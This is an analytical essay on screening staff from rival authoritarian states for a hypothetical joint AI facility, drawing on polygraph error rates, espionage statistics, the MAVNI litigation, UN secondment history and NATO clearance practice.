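The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence on the polygraph in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The Council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten. Of the 9,990 loyal employees, 1,598 (16 per cent) would also fail, so someone who failed would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy.

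The test correctly classifies most spies and most loyal employees. But there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so even with a modest error rate, it flags far more loyal employees than spies.

Examiners can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger signs of deception before they fail anyone. In the Council's stricter version, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. This version classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, whereas passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

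Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than this. The Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, in which the examiner could ask about one particular act. Screening questions are vaguer, so an honest physicist asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not be sure of the answer.

The Council also found evidence that honest people may react much as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Scientists from a rival state could easily fit both descriptions, so the test might wrongly flag more than 16 per cent of them. A real agent may have been trained for the test. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Cuban intelligence gave two American recruits practice polygraphs in 1985. One of them, Ana Montes, became the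 top Cuba specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba for 17 years.

The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff. It thought they might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, largely because people believe they work. If an agency did use them, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. Doctors often treat a weak screening test this way, but they usually have a better second test, and the Council pointed out that the polygraph has no equivalent. The obvious follow-up is a background investigation, which works least well on people from closed states.

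### A thousand staff from a rival state

The same arithmetic applies to interviews, records searches or a whole vetting system. Suppose a joint facility has 1,000 staff from a rival authoritarian state, and its vetting has the error rates of the Council's first example. It catches 80 per cent of the staff tasked by an intelligence service and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what share of staff are tasked, so the table gives the results for two assumed shares.

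| | 2% tasked | 20% tasked |
|---|---|---|
| Tasked staff | 20 | 200 |
| Tasked staff caught | 16 | 160 |
| Tasked staff missed | 4 | 40 |
| Other staff wrongly flagged | about 157 | 128 |
| Chance that a flagged person is tasked | 9% | 56% |
| Chance that someone who passes is tasked | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 18 |

If 2 per cent of those screened are agents, the main problem is false alarms. A facility that dismissed everyone it flagged would lose about ten honest scientists for every agent it removed. It could instead investigate the 173 flagged people further, but if each case took a month, one investigator would need more than 14 years.

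If 20 per cent are tasked, the flags are much more accurate, with more than half of them correct. But a security office that judged itself only by its successes would overlook the 40 agents it had cleared, ten times as many as before. If the facility refused everyone it flagged and filled the vacancies from the same pool, it would have about 56 agents among its 1,000 staff.

At that point, missed agents matter more than false alarms. When a scientist is wrongly refused, the project loses that person's work, which may be serious, but one missed agent with the right access could copy the model weights. A facility with four agents inside might hope that none works near the weights, but one with 40 would have to assume that some do and design its access rules accordingly.

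A second check would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose the facility ran two checks with the same error rates and refused anyone who failed either. In the 20 per cent case, it would miss only 8 agents but wrongly refuse about 235 honest people. This assumes the errors are independent, which is optimistic because a well-prepared cover story could get past both an interviewer and a records search. The Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining methods but found no serious research on it.

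The 80 per cent detection rate is also optimistic. If training let half of the 200 agents pass a single check, the facility would miss 100 of them.

Probably only a small share of scientists who apply on their own initiative have been assigned to spy, but a rival government that nominates staff for secondment largely chooses that share itself. Unlike a disease, a government can also study the screening. It can notice which nominees the facility refuses and send people with cleaner records next time.

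### Known spies by country of birth

The most direct attempt to measure espionage rates by origin is *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Nowrasteh used court cases, government announcements and news reports to list 1,485 people identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, including some who had not yet faced trial. He then compared the number of spies born in each country with the number of people from that country who lived in or visited the United States.

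More than half of the people Nowrasteh counts as spies had broken arms-export law, and many of them were supplying Mexican drug cartels, which has little to do with espionage in the usual sense. He therefore also gives figures that exclude the arms cases.

| Country of birth | Identified spies | Annual chance of being an identified spy | Spies without arms cases | Annual chance without arms cases |
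|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Taiwan | 41 | 1 in 517,000 | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |

Excluding the arms cases, people born in China were about 42 times as likely as native-born Americans to be identified as spies. Supporters of exclusion could fairly cite that ratio, but the rate for Chinese-born people was only 1 in 614,000 a year. At that rate, a group of 1,000 would produce one identified spy about every six centuries.

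Taiwan is a democracy and an American partner, yet people born there had a higher rate than people born in Russia once the arms cases are left out. This is a reason not to read the table as a measure of what authoritarian governments do to their citizens. Immigrants' occupations, which Nowrasteh doesn't adjust for, may explain part of the difference, since an engineer at a chip company has access to more secrets than a cook.

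The study's main weakness for a joint facility is that it divides the number of spies by everyone from a country, including tourists. A facility needs to know the rate among people with access to valuable secrets. The total includes each arrival on a temporary visa, so a week's holiday counts as much as a year in a laboratory. The rate among Chinese-born scientists who handle secrets must be much higher than 1 in 614,000, but the data can't show how much higher.

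The list, like the trade-secret cases, leaves out spies who were never caught and partly reflects where investigators looked. Nowrasteh suspects that amateurs, who may be common among people stealing technology for China, get caught more often than trained officers. He also notes that prosecutors may overlook spies from friendly countries.

Country of birth is also an imperfect guide to whom a spy works for. Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies were working for their home countries unless he had evidence to the contrary, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is. Even so, 65 of the 276 people he lists as spying for China were born in the United States. He concludes that the danger doesn't justify a ban on immigration from China, though it does justify keeping out people who appear to be spies.

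### Spies who held clearances

Herbig, who worked for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research office, studied 209 American citizens who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. Of these, 138 held a security clearance when they began, which means a government had already checked them and decided to trust them with secrets.

Clearances may still be useful. People with clearances have more secrets to sell, so one would expect to find many of them on any list of spies. Herbig doesn't say how many cleared people stayed honest, or how many would-be spies failed to get a clearance, so her figures can't be used to calculate how often clearances fail. But they show that the most thorough check a government offers can miss a spy, even when the person has lived where investigators can ask questions.

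About a third of the 67 people who began spying from 1990 onwards were naturalised citizens. Thirty of the 67 acted at least partly out of loyalty to another country or cause, and 13 of those 30 were born in the United States. Walter Kendall Myers, a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell, was drawn to the Cuban revolution. Cuban intelligence recruited him and told him to find a job with access to secrets. The State Department later gave him a top secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for about 30 years.

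Myers was already working for a foreign intelligence service when the government cleared him, so a perfect check would have found him. The same is true of James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who was paid from 1997 to write papers for a contact in China. He travelled to China to meet the contact and exchanged dozens of emails with him. In 2001, Fondren took a job with the US Pacific Command and got his top secret clearance back. The FBI found him seven years later through a different spy case. A name in an address book from that case led agents to his go-between, whom they arrested at Fondren's house.

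### The US Army's foreign-born recruits

The US Army's Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI) programme is the closest thing to a natural experiment in screening foreign nationals. From 2009 to 2017, it recruited 10,892 people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents but spoke languages the Army needed or had medical training. They could become citizens after serving honourably.

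The Army's checks on these recruits grew steadily stricter. From February 2012, they had to pass the background investigation that other soldiers needed for a top secret clearance. They also had to undergo a search of nine government databases and a separate counterintelligence review. In September 2016, the Pentagon ordered new database searches every two years for as long as they worked for the department, even through a contractor. The order would have covered a former recruit who drove a lorry for Boeing and had no access to secrets.

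Seventeen of these soldiers, all US citizens by then, sued. In January 2019, Judge Thomas Zilly of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled in *Tiwari et al v. Mattis* that the repeat searches discriminated by national origin and that the Pentagon hadn't shown they were necessary. His ruling sets out much of the evidence. The Department of Justice (2019) told Congress that April that it would not appeal.

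Pentagon witnesses acknowledged that no MAVNI soldier who had become a citizen had ever been charged with espionage or any other crime. The soldiers' lawyers estimated that there were more than 5,000 such citizens. That record is good but limited as evidence. Even if those soldiers were a random sample, zero charges among 5,000 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,700. The soldiers had also already been screened, so the record could mean that screening worked, that there was little to find, or that a few spies were never caught.

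The judge called the Pentagon's strongest-looking comparison "meaningless". The Pentagon had found 13 per cent of MAVNI soldiers unsuitable for service or for access to secrets, while it denied clearances to only 1 per cent of everyone else. The judge objected that the first figure combines two decisions and the second covers only one. A high rejection rate is also weak evidence of espionage, because a check with the Council's 16 per cent error rate would flag more than 13 per cent of a group that contained no spies.

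Some of the warning signs turned out to be poor. An official had said that recruits joined using fraudulent visas for nonexistent universities, but his only example at trial was the University of Northern New Jersey, a fake college that the Department of Homeland Security had set up to catch corrupt visa brokers. Another warning sign was a recruit who said he would help China in a crisis, but he also called himself Josef Stalin and wore Nazi clothing. An intelligence service would presumably choose someone less conspicuous.

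A more serious case was that of Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen who signed up through MAVNI but never reached basic training. The FBI had been investigating since 2015 or 2016, and he was under arrest and awaiting trial when the Pentagon's witnesses testified. Zilly noted that Ji had been detected even before the 2016 rules. But it seems that an FBI investigation detected him, and the case doesn't show whether the Army's own checks would have stopped him.

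The Pentagon also had classified reports on the programme. Its witnesses said the reports described hostile governments trying to place agents in MAVNI or recruit soldiers already in it, as well as unexplained wealth and hidden foreign contacts. Zilly decided not to read them, partly because the soldiers' lawyers could not have answered them. He reasoned that even if the threat was real, the Pentagon could investigate anyone it had reason to suspect, and it hadn't shown that searching every recruit again would help. The reports may justify caution, but outsiders can't use them to estimate how many recruits were spies.

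The delays did cause visible harm. Valdeta Mehanja, a sergeant with more than 2,000 hours of flying experience, passed the age limit for applying to become an Army helicopter pilot while a temporary ban on clearances for MAVNI soldiers was in force. MAVNI recruits were unusually valuable to the Army. About two-thirds had finished a degree, compared with 9 per cent of other recruits, and about 8 per cent left within three years, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

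The programme provides better evidence about the burdens of screening than about how many spies it stops. The Army never screened similar groups to different standards and compared the results, and most of its recruits did not handle anything as valuable as model weights.

### Spies who start after the check

All these figures describe people at one moment, and even a perfect check would miss someone who turned to spying afterwards.

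Many of the spies Herbig studied probably began this way. Harold James Nicholson joined the CIA in the 1980s, rose to run one of its foreign stations, and started selling secrets to Russia only in June 1994, after an expensive divorce. Of Herbig's spies who began in 1990 or later, half were at least 40 and about three in five volunteered. Herbig doesn't give the dates of their last background checks, but a middle-aged volunteer will often have passed one before he thought of spying.

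She found very few citizens who spied because someone coerced them. This finding is less reassuring for a joint facility, because most staff from an authoritarian state would have close family within that government's reach.

Vetting by an ally has the same limit on timing and can also miss existing ties, as it did with Klaus Fuchs and later with Herman Simm, an Estonian defence official who spied for Russia.

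### Continuous monitoring

The usual answer to the timing problem is to keep checking staff after they are cleared. American top secret clearances used to run five or six years before a new investigation, and secret clearances ten or eleven. A newer system, continuous evaluation, uses computers to search for new arrests, debts and similar records between investigations. The Pentagon planned to enrol everyone with a clearance by the end of 2021.

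Automated record checks should shorten the time between a warning sign and someone noticing it. They help less with a foreign scientist whose debts, bank accounts and relatives are in her home country, because they cover mostly American records.

There is little public evidence that monitoring catches spies. In the MAVNI case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found that the Pentagon had offered no statistics or other evidence that a new database search every two years would uncover anything the original checks had missed. The ruling concerned only those repeat searches, and the soldiers who sued did not challenge continuous evaluation, which applies to everyone.

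Herbig found that 37 per cent of Americans who began spying before 1980 spied for at least five years, compared with 26 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 per cent of those who began later. Better monitoring might explain part of the fall, but some of it is due to the study ending in 2015, since a person who started in 2013 could not have reached five years by then. The figures also exclude any long-serving spies who have not been caught.

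Nicholson failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, about 16 months after he began spying. The CIA took the result as grounds for investigation rather than proof. Investigators put him under surveillance and examined his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him in November 1996. The National Research Council later said agencies should use the test in much this way. A check at hiring could not have caught him, because he had not yet begun spying. But this is a single success, and it does not show how many honest colleagues may have failed the same test.

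Repeating a crude test on everyone would be a mistake. If a check wrongly flags 16 per cent of honest staff each time, and its errors are independent, five rounds over ten years would flag 58 per cent of them at least once. Security officers would soon ignore the flags, or honest staff would leave.

Monitoring people's work is probably more useful. An alarm on large uploads, which might have exposed Linwei Ding, identifies specific files and the day they were copied. An investigator can then ask why someone copied them, which is a much better question than whether that person is loyal. The Council's evidence supports this approach. Polygraphs did better than chance when examiners asked about a specific incident, and the Council expected them to do worse in general screening. Computer logs also work as well for people from closed states as for anyone else, because the facility creates the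 records itself.

A facility would still have to keep false alarms to a number its security office can handle. If 1,000 researchers each triggered one a year, the office would have about four to resolve every working day, which is feasible if most take ten minutes. Logs do not catch an agent who memorises methods or copies only what the job allows. Someone also has to monitor the people who run the logging system, who in a joint facility might come from the rival state too.

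## Whether staff can be independent of an authoritarian home government

Vetting and computer logs help a facility's managers catch people who work for a foreign government. Managers of a joint facility would also want their staff to be free to refuse such work. Supporters of exclusion think Chinese scientists have no such freedom, and they usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of June 2017.

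### Article 7

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of it. The article doesn't mention citizens who live abroad.

Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton read China's National Intelligence Law as covering Chinese citizens wherever they live. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes further and treats the law as an announcement that Beijing would compel its people to steal secrets from the rest of the world. That reads too much into a duty to assist, though the duty is broad. Less than a month after the law passed, Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, described its obligations as ill-defined and open-ended. He thought the risks fell particularly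 on the Chinese colleagues of foreigners who do business or study in China, and he was especially concerned by signs that the law's drafters were trying to shift these duties from defence to offence.

On a narrower reading, the words "in accordance with the law" might mean that an intelligence officer can demand help only when another law permits it. Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that citizens and organisations must assist intelligence work, but said China asks its companies to obey local law in other countries, according to the Financial Times. He didn't say whether the same applies to a scientist employed by a foreign laboratory. The American counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), was more cautious than the senators. It warned that Chinese laws may compel help from Chinese citizens who work for American firms in China, where the police can easily reach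 them.

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, paid a Chinese law firm for a 37-page opinion on its obligations and sent it to American regulators. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, found the lawyers' argument unconvincing, according to the essay *Huawei*.

The dispute over how to read Article 7 matters less than the attention it gets suggests. To benefit from the narrow reading, a researcher would have to refuse an intelligence officer's request and, if the officer persisted, convince a Chinese court that the law's wording allowed the refusal. The officer may not need the law anyway. In Operation Fox Hunt, Chinese agents threatened a man's family instead. Repealing Article 7 would therefore change little for a scientist whose parents live in China.

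The law probably does make one difference. If a scientist tells the officer that her contract forbids her to help and that he has no right to ask, he can now answer that Chinese law requires her to.

### The international civil servant

Since 1945, governments have tried to solve this problem by creating international civil servants, who answer only to the international body they work for. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and staff swear an oath to the same effect. The article also requires member states to respect the staff's international role and not try to influence them. An employee from an authoritarian state can meet her obligations only if her government also complies.

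The Soviet Union did not let its citizens on the UN staff work independently of it, according to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). In 1984, the UN and its agencies employed 773 Soviet citizens, including 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency and 51 at the World Health Organization. Moscow chose them for particular posts and moved them between short UN contracts and jobs in its own ministries. The Soviet mission to the UN reviewed their work. When Moscow had no qualified candidate for a post it wanted, it falsified a CV. When one KGB officer went home for a year, a Spanish manual labourer under Soviet supervision formally filled his senior political post.

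Each Soviet employee of the UN handed his entire salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission, who gave him back the normal pay for a Soviet official of his rank plus 10 per cent. The practice began in the early 1960s, after the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young diplomats in international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars. By the mid-1980s, it brought in about $20 million a year, or roughly $26,000 per employee. Staff also had to surrender their UN pension contributions when they left.

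The committee's report says that about a quarter of the Soviet staff in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. It also says that the intelligence services had recruited many of the others and that all of them had to help the KGB when asked. American intelligence agencies prepared the report during the Cold War, and it doesn't explain how they arrived at a quarter. The share might be lower in a laboratory, because many of the UN posts were diplomatic.

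Even so, the estimate suggests that the higher share assumed earlier for a joint facility, 20 per cent, is not absurd for staff whom a government selects itself. If the share were 25 per cent, with the same error rates, about 1 in 14 of the people who passed vetting would be agents. And if all staff had to help their government on request, finding those who were already agents would do little to reduce the risk. A security office would do better to assess what each person could access if asked to help.

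The UN's policies made Soviet control easier. In 1957, after twenty new countries had joined, the General Assembly recommended hiring more people on fixed-term contracts, including officials on loan from their governments, so that newer members would get a fairer share of posts. By 1986, Communist states allowed their nationals to serve only for limited periods. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Facing Budget Crisis at Start of 41st Session* reported that the Secretariat had long accepted this practice, although it violated the organisation's principles. A joint facility that wants a balance of nationalities will also be tempted to accept whomever a member state offers and let that state decide how long they stay.

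### Vladimir Yakimetz

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet employee of the UN, tried to stay there after breaking with Moscow. The Soviet mission had recommended him in 1977 for a job in the Russian translation service, and he later moved to a planning office. His first letter of appointment didn't mention secondment, but the second, for one year ending on 26 December 1983, described him as on secondment from the Soviet government, and he accepted it without comment.

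The International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987) describes the case of Yakimetz, a UN employee who also held Soviet government posts. In early 1983, Soviet officials were thinking of replacing him with someone they had already chosen, and they wanted him to help train that person. Someone suggested that he go to Moscow to do this, but the UN refused him leave. On 8 February, his manager told him he hoped to extend Yakimetz's contract. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from his Soviet government posts the day after that. He assured the Secretary-General that he would go on doing his UN job.

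The UN put Yakimetz on paid leave and barred him from its buildings, then promoted him while he was still barred. His manager continued to praise his work, but in November, officials acting for the Secretary-General told him that his contract would end the following month. They hadn't consulted the manager, who called this "extraordinary". An aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that an extension required Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

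Yakimetz lost his case at the UN's staff tribunal in 1984. Three years later, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found by 11 votes to 3 that the tribunal had made no error of law concerning the UN Charter, according to a United Nations summary (1987). The Secretary-General had by then conceded that the law didn't prevent him from giving Yakimetz another job. The tribunal accepted that he had considered doing so and decided against it. The ICJ judges said the tribunal might have concluded from remarks by the Secretary-General's officials that the lack of Soviet consent had mattered more than he admitted. But their task was to look for legal errors, and they would not retry the case.

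Under this ruling, an international employer may keep someone who breaks with the government that lent him, but it doesn't have to. The United States wanted the International Court of Justice to clarify what secondment means, but the Court did not address this because the UN committee that referred the case had not asked about it.

The tribunal had also mentioned a "widely held belief" that staff who cut their ties with their home countries no longer qualify for UN jobs. The Court traced this to the views of some delegates in 1953, which the General Assembly never adopted. An employer that applied this belief would dismiss staff for becoming independent of their home countries.

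### American pressure on UN staff

Democracies have interfered with international staff too. In January 1953, President Truman's *Executive Order 10422* (Truman Library) required loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to, including a full FBI field investigation of anyone who held, or was being considered for, an internationally recruited post. In a *Circular airgram* to American diplomats that year, the State Department welcomed a panel of jurists' finding that the Secretary-General "can and should rid" the Secretariat of Americans engaged in subversion against their country.

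Screening was less intrusive than the Soviet system because the FBI didn't tell translators what to translate. But an employee who knew that a bad report from Washington could end her UN career had good reason to avoid displeasing the US government. In *David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak* (1984), the First Circuit appeals court ruled that parts of the order violated the US constitution's free speech protections when officials applied them to people seeking jobs at the WHO. Although it took 31 years, an American was at least able to sue his own government over the order and win.

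The other American case involved espionage. After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN body called UNSCOM inspected Iraq's weapons programmes, mainly with experts whom governments had lent it and continued to pay. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN inspection teams, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. The Institute for Public Accuracy, an American campaign group, quotes both the report and a denial two months earlier by Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, that his inspectors were spies. Butler and the Post could both have been honest, since the Post reported that UNSCOM had been deceived.

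A UN panel then recommended using the organisation's own employees as inspectors wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The plan for UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, followed this advice (United Nations, 2000). The UN would hire and pay most of the staff, who would be subject to Article 100. Government-paid experts could take part only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. The plan also limited some information to people who needed it for their work.

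Under UN contracts, home governments no longer paid the inspectors or decided when they would leave. This would not necessarily have stopped the kind of operation the Post described, because an intelligence service can tell its agent to apply for a UN job, as the Soviet Union did for decades. The change may also have cost the inspectors some expertise. By April 2000, about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had gone, though the long halt in inspections was probably part of the reason. Staff still on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs.

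### Russian physicists and their foreign partners

An authoritarian government may also suspect its own scientists of giving too much to foreigners. Between 2015 and 2023, Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested eleven physicists for treason in cases connected with hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). Three have since died, according to *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026), published by the Russian science outlet T-invariant. In May 2026, a court sentenced the last two, Valery Zvegintsev, 82, and Vladislav Galkin, to twelve and a half years each.

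Several of the cases arose from joint European projects. The FSB accused Viktor Kudryavtsev of passing secrets to a research institute in Belgium. Valery Golubkin and his superior, Anatoly Gubanov, had worked with European partners on HEXAFLY-INT, a design for a civil hypersonic airliner, and each was sentenced to twelve years in prison. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the evidence against Golubkin included model aircraft and the business card of an engineer at the European Space Agency. His lawyer told The Insider that the case was based on reports that anyone could read.

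Outsiders can't always tell which foreign partnership led to a prosecution, because the courts heard much of the evidence in secret. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian physicist sentenced to 14 years in prison for collaborative work* (2024) links Anatoly Maslov's conviction to a project with the EU. But Pesquisa FAPESP's *Open letter defends Russian scientists arrested for treason* reports that the authorities accused Maslov, Zvegintsev and a third colleague, Alexander Shiplyuk, of giving secrets to China. If so, working with a country friendly to Russia was no safer than working with the EU.

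Official permission may not have protected them either. Supporters of Zvegintsev and Galkin say the security services had approved their publications and conference trips in advance (Trevelyan, 2026, *Two Russian hypersonic scientists get long jail terms at closed-door treason trial*). Colleagues at the Siberian institute where Maslov, Zvegintsev and Shiplyuk worked wrote in an open letter that the state rewarded them for presenting their results to other scientists, and that any paper or talk could now lead to a treason charge. After the arrests, a group of young researchers asked the regional FSB what they could safely do, and T-invariant heard that they were told, roughly, to work well and not do anything bad. One source at the institute knew three young colleagues who had left because of the cases.

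These men worked at Russian institutes, so their cases aren't direct evidence of how Russia would treat its citizens working at an international laboratory. But such staff would share technical knowledge with foreigners as part of their job. A Russian engineer who explains a training method to a Canadian colleague could be charged with treason years later, under a different security chief. She might protect herself by explaining as little as possible. She might also report on her colleagues to prove her loyalty. One of the eleven, Alexander Kuranov, cooperated with investigators and testified against at least one other defendant. He was sentenced to seven years, although the legal minimum was twelve.

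### Chinese travel limits

China has begun to control the movements of the people a joint AI project would want. In 2026, the authorities reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, amid fears that Western companies were poaching them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). In late September, Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave the country. According to 정's Korean summary of that report, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026), those affected include founders of leading start-ups. China had long placed similar limits on university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies. Even short private trips need approval, according to Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026).

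Broader rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people deemed to endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). One ground is a suspected breach of export controls or technology trade rules. A Chinese researcher who brought a useful method from Hangzhou to a shared laboratory might well fall under that description.

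If Beijing joined a project, it would presumably let its chosen scientists leave. It could also end a posting without notifying the laboratory, because a researcher who visited home might not get permission to return, whatever her contract said. If her husband and son had needed permission to accompany her and hadn't received it, she would have a strong reason to follow officials' instructions while abroad. The stated purpose of requiring permission for families is to keep technology in the country, and no public report shows Beijing using the requirement to make anyone spy, but keeping a scientist's family at home gives officials that power even if they didn't intend it.

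### Protection for staff

These cases suggest that staff from authoritarian states may need protection from their governments as well as scrutiny by their employer. The two can support each other, because a scientist who expects help is more likely to report an approach from their government. Yakimetz's Soviet colleagues could see that after he broke with Moscow, the UN shut him out within weeks and let his contract run out within the year. The UN may have helped him most by refusing him leave to go to Moscow, whatever its reason.

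An organisation that needs every member's cooperation puts that cooperation at risk when it protects staff from their home governments. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the UN Secretary-General had blocked some Soviet personnel moves but depended on Moscow's support for his diplomacy. The director of a joint AI project would be in a similar position if the rival state supplied a fifth of the budget and one of its engineers asked to stay rather than return home. If the director agreed, the rival would accuse the project of poaching, and sometimes the accusation would be correct.

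Protection also has to be available to people who haven't defected. Most scientists who receive an awkward visit from an official will want to keep their job and their passport. They need someone at the facility who can take a report in confidence, preferably someone from outside their own country's delegation.

### Pay, contracts and family

A facility can loosen some of a scientist's ties to her government. Paying her directly guarantees little financial independence, even though pay looks like the easiest tie to loosen. The UN paid its Soviet staff directly, but the Soviet mission then collected the money from them as kickbacks. An employer can watch for signs of this, such as a well-paid engineer who lives in an official compound and never seems to have any money, but it can't trace cash handed over inside an embassy.

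Control over the contract matters more. If the home government must agree to each renewal, staff know that it can end their employment. A laboratory can remove that power by hiring people directly, for long enough to make the job a career. It also has to be willing to keep staff when their government objects, which the UN was not in Yakimetz's case.

The host country decides whether a scientist can stay after her job ends. A right to stay would give her somewhere to go if she refused an order from her home government, and the laboratory could negotiate for that right before it opened. Members that lend staff would probably object, since they want their people back.

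Pressure through family is much harder for an employer to remove. It can pay to move a spouse and children if their government lets them leave, but it can't move two sets of grandparents, a brother with a state job and everyone else an official might visit. Property is a similar but smaller problem. A laboratory could in principle compensate someone for losing a flat in Shanghai, but not for losing a house that has been in the family for generations.

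No employer can remove a person's wish to go home. A scientist who intends to return in three years has to think about her next job, and an authoritarian government may have a say in whether she gets one. Even if she is completely honest, she may find it hard to refuse that government's requests. Someone whose partner, children and plans are all in the host country can refuse much more easily. But a facility that hired only such people would turn away most scientists who came straight from the rival state, including nearly everyone the rival wanted to send.

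## How existing multinational projects clear their staff

No employer can fully protect a scientist from her home government's pressure, so a joint facility has to decide how far to trust what that government says about her. Existing multinational projects answer this question in different ways. Each NATO member vouches for its own citizens, and the others accept its word. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does not require security clearances. The partners in the International Space Station share a spacecraft, but each controls its own part. Comparing these arrangements requires knowing who checks the staff, who can reject a person, what the project withholds from whom, and how the arrangement has failed.

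### NATO

NATO's members rely on home-state vouching, in which each government clears its own nationals and the others accept the result. A treaty on the security of NATO information, published in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen as *Verdrag tussen de Partijen bij het Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag*, requires each member to clear its own nationals before they take up official duties that give access to information classified Confidential or higher. Each member must also set up a national security authority, and in practice these authorities run the system.

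NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) sets the common standard. For the Confidential and Secret levels, the minimum check covers up to the past five years. Investigators verify the applicant's identity, study a questionnaire and search police and security records. For Cosmic Top Secret, the highest level, they normally go back ten years. They also examine the applicant's finances, education, jobs and military service, and interview people who can give an unbiased opinion. A clearance lasts up to ten years at the two lower levels and up to seven at the highest.

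Authorities must consider whether a foreign intelligence service could pressure an applicant through relatives, but they may still grant clearance if the applicant's loyalty is otherwise undisputed. A facility with staff from an authoritarian state would need a similar rule to avoid refusing clearance to nearly all of them.

The other members learn very little from this work. When someone takes a job at a NATO office, her government confirms her clearance on a short form that lists her name, date and place of birth, nationality, clearance level and expiry date. Apart from a line for remarks, the form has no space for what the investigators found, so the office can't tell from it whether that was large debts, a brother in Moscow, or nothing.

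Only the home authority, which issued the clearance, can take it away. A NATO office decides what its staff need to see and must report any concerns about them, but the home authority judges whether those concerns matter. The directive has no procedure for another member to overrule that judgment. When a clearance comes up for renewal, the country where the person works searches its own records if the home authority asks, which gives the home authority a useful second source of information for its decision.

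NATO is much stricter about people from outside the alliance. A member may employ a foreign citizen in its armed forces or ministries and let him see NATO secrets, but only if it already shares its own secrets of the same kind and level with his country. The member must also be able to prosecute him, and he may not see NATO's nuclear information. A Chinese citizen would almost certainly fail the first condition, however good his record, because it depends on his country.

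As an exception, the head of a NATO body can let an uncleared interpreter from outside the alliance see particular documents, even at the top classification level, if a job needs a native speaker and no cleared one is available. The permission doesn't extend to NATO's general computer systems. Security depends mainly on limiting what the interpreter can access, because there may be no time to vet them.

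### Herman Simm

Home-state vouching is only as reliable as the people who run it, and for several years a Russian spy ran Estonia's part. The spy, Herman Simm, had been national police director before he moved to the defence ministry and took charge of the system for handling classified information. He dealt with security clearances for military, security and intelligence staff, according to eesti.ca, an Estonian Canadian news site. The Baltic Times' *Simm gets 12 years for treason* reported that his job also included signing agreements with partner countries on protecting secrets.

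Simm had been spying for Russia since 1995. When Estonia joined NATO in 2004, he gained access to many of the alliance's secrets, according to RFE/RL (2009), the American-funded broadcaster. He lost his post in 2006 but stayed at the ministry as an adviser and kept copying documents. Police arrested him in September 2008, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison the following February.

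Published counts of what Simm passed on vary widely. HeraldNet's *Estonian official convicted of treason in spy case* (2009) reports that Estonia's prosecutor-general spoke of at least "a few hundred" classified documents, while investigators said nearly 3,000. The Associated Press (2019) reported more than 2,000 pages. Some of these figures may count pages and others documents. A classified NATO report called him the most damaging spy in the alliance's history, according to *The damage done by Simm is now said to be considerable* in Maclean's.

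Simm's Russian handlers also wanted him to look for people they could recruit, which may have been worse than the documents. Clearance files would have been ideal for this, because they record people's debts, drinking and family trouble. These reports contain no claim that Simm knowingly cleared another agent. But an ally that received a confirmation from his office couldn't have known whether the clearance was sound or corrupt.

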